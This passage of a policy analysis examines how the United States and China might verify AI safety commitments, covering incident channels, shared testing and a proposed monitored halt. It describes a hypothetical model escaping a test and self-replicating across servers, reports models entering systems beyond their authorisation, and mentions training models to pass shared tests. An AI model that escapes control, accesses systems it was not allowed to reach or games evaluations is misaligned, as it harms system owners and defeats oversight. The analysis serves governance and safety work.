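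When a rule can't target the danger precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest setting cautious limits and reviewing them regularly. Inspectors could also go beyond a fixed list of questions by having people or AI agents attack the model inside the secured machine, trying whatever seems promising. This would find more faults, but human testers pose a bigger risk to the lab's secrets because they see and remember the model's answers.

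Another reply is to verify the process instead of the outcome. Inspectors would ask whether capable testers had enough time and computing power, whether they were free to report bad results, who received those results and what the lab did next. The White House accord takes roughly this approach, since auditors check whether a company's controls work but don't have to certify that its models are safe.

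This can encourage paperwork. A lab could hold every meeting, fill in every form and still release a dangerous model. Inspectors can reduce this risk by looking for evidence that the lab has given something up for safety, such as by delaying a release or abandoning a training run. A lab that has run hundreds of tests over two years without ever changing its plans has probably paid little attention to the results, though it could have been very lucky.

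A lab's process is also closer to what a rival government wants to know about. An official in Washington who fears that Chinese labs are skipping tests to get ahead needs to know whether they are taking about as much care as American labs. Inspectors could establish this while the science of testing is still incomplete. The official doesn't need proof that the Chinese models are safe, which no American lab could provide for its own models either. But if both countries rely on the same inadequate tests, each could truthfully certify the other's labs as careful, and both could release models with the same undiscovered fault.

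## What the United States and China have agreed and what has been proposed

The United States and China have not agreed to any of these inspections, audits or joint tests. During 2026 they agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious accidents. In November, American officials described two general principles the presidents had accepted. Neither government has published a way to verify any of this.

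### The September texts

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which reveals little about their content. Trade officials meet often, so the talks had an existing venue, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could now delay discussion of AI accidents.

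US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for an incident channel at that weekend's meetings, a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of the results. The table compares the AI passages from the two accounts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

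| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Deadline for a warning | None | None |

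The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses the term for all AI. It could still cause trouble in a dispute, because most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official looking for an excuse could claim that a promise about "SI incidents" didn't cover an ordinary model that had hacked into a hospital's network.

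The presidents also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the new contacts between officials as an effort to make the relationship depend less on the two leaders getting along.

### November: a speech, a summit and a missing meeting

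Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in New York on 10 November. According to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the United States expected the two countries to share how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. This was the closest either government had come to discussing what labs do before an accident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not include this expectation. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange or who would staff the channel.

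Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the arguments over AI chips unresolved. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

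Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, but worded it in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting says Xi called for joint efforts to keep AI under human control, but it describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

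It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described it as planned for that month. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that it had happened. They may have met without announcing it, or either could argue that the presidents' conversation counted as an "exchange". Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

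The table lists each commitment and how the other side might discover a breach.

| Commitment | How firm it is | How the other side would discover a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an AI dialogue | In both governments' texts | Officials would fail to turn up |
| Warn of serious incidents | In both texts, without a definition or deadline | It would have to learn of the incident some other way |
| Exchange testing practices | Bessent's expectation | It would receive nothing, or nothing useful |
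| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's account, undefined | There is nothing specific to breach |
| Involve humans in military decisions | Bessent's account, in two versions | Perhaps only in a war |

The last of these has a precedent. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed, according to The Standard. That promise has no means of verification either. It may still be worth having, because neither government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

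### What each government wants

Trump's main reason for refusing limits is that the United States is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). Three days later, on the day the companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, he added that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). He also promised to "never stifle" the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

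This is a good argument against sharing research, but a weaker one against safety commitments. In the Armstrong race model, a leader that could rely on the laggard's precautions could take precautions itself and still win. The leading country therefore has a lot to gain from binding its rival to good safety practice, as long as it can verify the promise and doesn't have to give away its methods. Trump might fairly reply that nobody can yet guarantee either condition.

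Beijing's public position is friendlier to cooperation. In September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. A few days later, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi had called for shared international rules and technical standards in July.

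China has its own reasons to say this. Rules that slowed everyone would do less harm to the country that is behind, and helping to write them would give China status it wants. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), calls for China to take a full part in AI discussions and for more countries to be heard. "Human control" is also easy to support while it has no precise meaning. Beijing does not appear to have offered Americans access to any Chinese lab.

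The American and Chinese governments have each suspected that the same proposal would help the other. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down, and argued that this would need cooperation with China. Trump dismissed the fears behind such calls as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to preserve the American lead. Both sides later softened their language, but a negotiator from either country would have to answer accusations at home of helping the other.

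Even talking has a drawback, because each side reveals something about itself. Former American officials used this as an argument for the talks, which they said would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could presumably read this argument in the South China Morning Post, and may have prepared their delegation accordingly.

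### An accident that nobody reports

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes reports that one side could then mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Suppose a model escapes from a test at Pellam, the invented company with an open internet connection nobody had noticed. It copies itself onto ten rented servers, some in a rival country, and the number of copies doubles every three days. Pellam discovers the escape on day 3 and tells its government, which decides to stay silent. On day 20, when there are about 1,000 copies, the rival's intelligence service reads an email about the escape.

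Without an incident channel, the rival doesn't know whether the escape was an accident or a deliberate attack. Asking may expose its source, and a public accusation will probably bring a denial, as Washington's did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. The rival can search its own networks for the copies, but it doesn't know what to look for. Its officials may also conclude that Pellam has a very capable model and tell their own labs to hurry.

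The channel in its September form would change only some of this. The rival's officials would know whom to call, and the two sides could talk before anyone retaliated. But Pellam's government could deny that anything serious had happened without clearly breaking a promise, because nobody has defined a serious incident. The rival would know the denial was false but couldn't prove it.

Now suppose the two governments have agreed that each must report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside its developer's control, within 24 hours of learning about it. Pellam's government has to call by day 4, when there are about 25 copies. It supplies the servers' addresses and a way to recognise the copies. Each side also asks the other a standard set of questions every month, so a question about escapes no longer suggests that the side asking has been reading the other's email.

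The technical details also help the rival judge whether the warning is honest. A government could falsely call an attack an accident, but it would be reluctant to hand over the information needed to stop the attack.

Pellam's government might still prefer to stay silent. Suppose reporting would do it 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and there is a 20% chance that the rival will find out anyway. If being caught does 4 units of harm, the expected harm from silence is 0.8, so silence is the better choice. If the agreed rules make silence a clear breach, and being caught then does 10 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 2 and reporting is better. But if the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected harm falls to 0.5 and silence is better again, even with the rules. The channel can therefore increase the penalty for concealment, but it still depends partly on the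 rival's spies to make discovery likely.

Radiation can reveal a nuclear accident that a government has not reported. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until instruments in Sweden detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others if an accident may send radiation across a border and threaten safety there. The United States and China both joined. Other countries have no similar way to detect an escaped AI model unless it damages something, but the convention shows that governments can agree quickly on what to report.

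A rule about unauthorised access would already have applied to real cases. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake this for an act of war. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the logs would have shown an intrusion from an American company's computers, and a prompt call would have been very valuable.

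A government can report only what its labs have noticed and told it. Anthropic, for example, took months to discover Claude's first break-in. A working channel therefore needs domestic rules that make labs look for incidents and report them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow but that California could go first. That might help, since most leading American labs are in the state, but Beijing would still need someone in the federal government to respond when it makes contact.

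### Proposals that need more verification

Even a well-designed warning comes after something has gone wrong. Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. The table ranks five proposals by how much verification they would need.

| Proposal | Verification needed | What a cheat would gain | How soon the other side would notice |
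|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Very little | Avoids embarrassment and keeps a model secret | Perhaps days if damage crosses the border; perhaps never if it doesn't |
| Shared test methods | Little | Useful methods in exchange for poor ones | Weeks, once its testers try them |
| Common red lines | A lot, if the line concerns software | A faster weapon or a more capable model | Months for a released model; perhaps never for a secret one |
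| Declared training runs | Chip lists, computing records and inspections | A surprise lead, perhaps of a few months | At the next check of the records, if the chips are known |
| A monitored halt | Monitoring of nearly all AI chips, and of research | Possibly a lasting lead over everyone | It has to be before the training run ends |

Sharing test methods is the natural next step, and Bessent has already raised it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder this. Methods for checking whether a model stops when instructed to would be good candidates for sharing, because they don't help anyone build a weapon.

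A government that handed over only outdated methods would gain little, and the other side's testers would soon find out. A lab might gain more by training its model to pass the shared tests. Testers could detect this with private questions, which CAISI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they would probably have to wait until the model was released. The bigger weakness is that exchanging methods doesn't commit anyone to use them, however good they are.

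A red line is a promise never to do a particular thing, or never to let a model do it, so the two sides need to define that thing in the same way. Yuyuan Tantian's suggested agenda for the November talks first asks the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour count as a severe loss of control. It then suggests agreeing on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a government that doesn't report. The last item is surprisingly demanding for a Chinese state-linked outlet. According to the commentary, a person on the Chinese side of the talks said that September had been too rushed for specifics, which the two countries planned to take up in November.

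Military red lines are especially hard to verify. An army that takes humans out of its decisions can react in seconds, so the temptation to break a promise to keep them involved grows as weapons get faster. The change might take only a few lines of code in a system that no foreign inspector will see. An army could also easily keep the letter of the promise but not its purpose. If an officer approved every target within two seconds because the computer had always been right so far, that would still count as human involvement.

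Declaring large training runs in advance, as in Daley's test case, would give each side some warning of what the other might soon be able to do. The value of the warning depends on how often the two sides check the records. An undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100 chips, so the other side could learn of it at about the time it finished if checks were monthly, but about two months later if they were quarterly. That delay might be tolerable if neither country expects a two-month lead to be decisive. Neither government appears to have proposed such declarations, and Trump's remarks about the American lead suggest that he would be hard to persuade.

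### The draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most complete proposal for a monitored halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could make it safe, even if that took decades, but people could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, which other powerful states could join later.

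The main limit is on the number of operations used in training:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

These limits are so strict that the agreement would have banned DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The institute chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount of training.

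Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the other limits fairly well, since at the 40% of full speed assumed before, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations but nearly five years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips, and the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices to do some of the inspectors' work. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since they could make models more dangerous without more chips.

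The plan depends heavily on the two countries' intelligence services. The coalition would first have to find existing chips, and the institute wants intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to coordinate the search. They would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power data, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers and information from their own sources. After that, the United States and China would each keep checking the other independently, with the agreement's support.

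The institute has good reason to want so much help. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 29 days. Satellites would probably miss it, and it would need only 0.1% of the chips that nobody has traced to an owner. Finding it would probably take a tip from an insider, a suspicious shipment or an intercepted message.

Intelligence services are awkward partners for this work. The CIA is already briefing American AI companies, and a Chinese official would reasonably ask whether those companies would also receive the agency's notes on Chinese data centres. A government that wanted to back its demands with threats of sabotage could also use a full list of those data centres to choose targets. The draft allows the coalition to disrupt a project to build superintelligence if sanctions and other pressure fail. One could answer that both countries will spy on each other's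 data centres anyway, and that an agreement would at least let them use the results for something other than competition.

A halt also offers the largest reward for cheating, because everyone else has stopped. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, with the earlier example's figures (a 20% chance that a secret effort succeeds, a cost of 0.5 and a deal worth 5), even catching every failed attempt wouldn't deter a cheat who expects to gain more than 27.5 from success. But if inspectors could cut the chance of success to 5%, exposing about 26% of failed attempts would be enough to deter a cheat from pursuing a prize of 40. Inspectors would therefore have to stop secret training runs before they finished, which is much harder than proving afterwards that they took place.

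The institute also concedes that the agreement would forgo useful new AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though the institute thinks the present course creates more. Even a university department that wanted 20 modern chips would have to put them under international supervision, and some of its researchers could no longer publish or even pursue certain ideas.

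Whether the agreement is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The institute argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. If they are right, the disruption to universities and stock markets is minor by comparison. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and expects AI to cure diseases could reasonably reject the agreement even if verification worked perfectly. Trump has compared the fear of AI to a hoax, so he is unlikely to accept a treaty based on that fear.

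The institute believes that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Rahman uses, after three years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits unless its restrictions on research worked. The institute accepts that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and its proposal includes a staged plan for building up to one.
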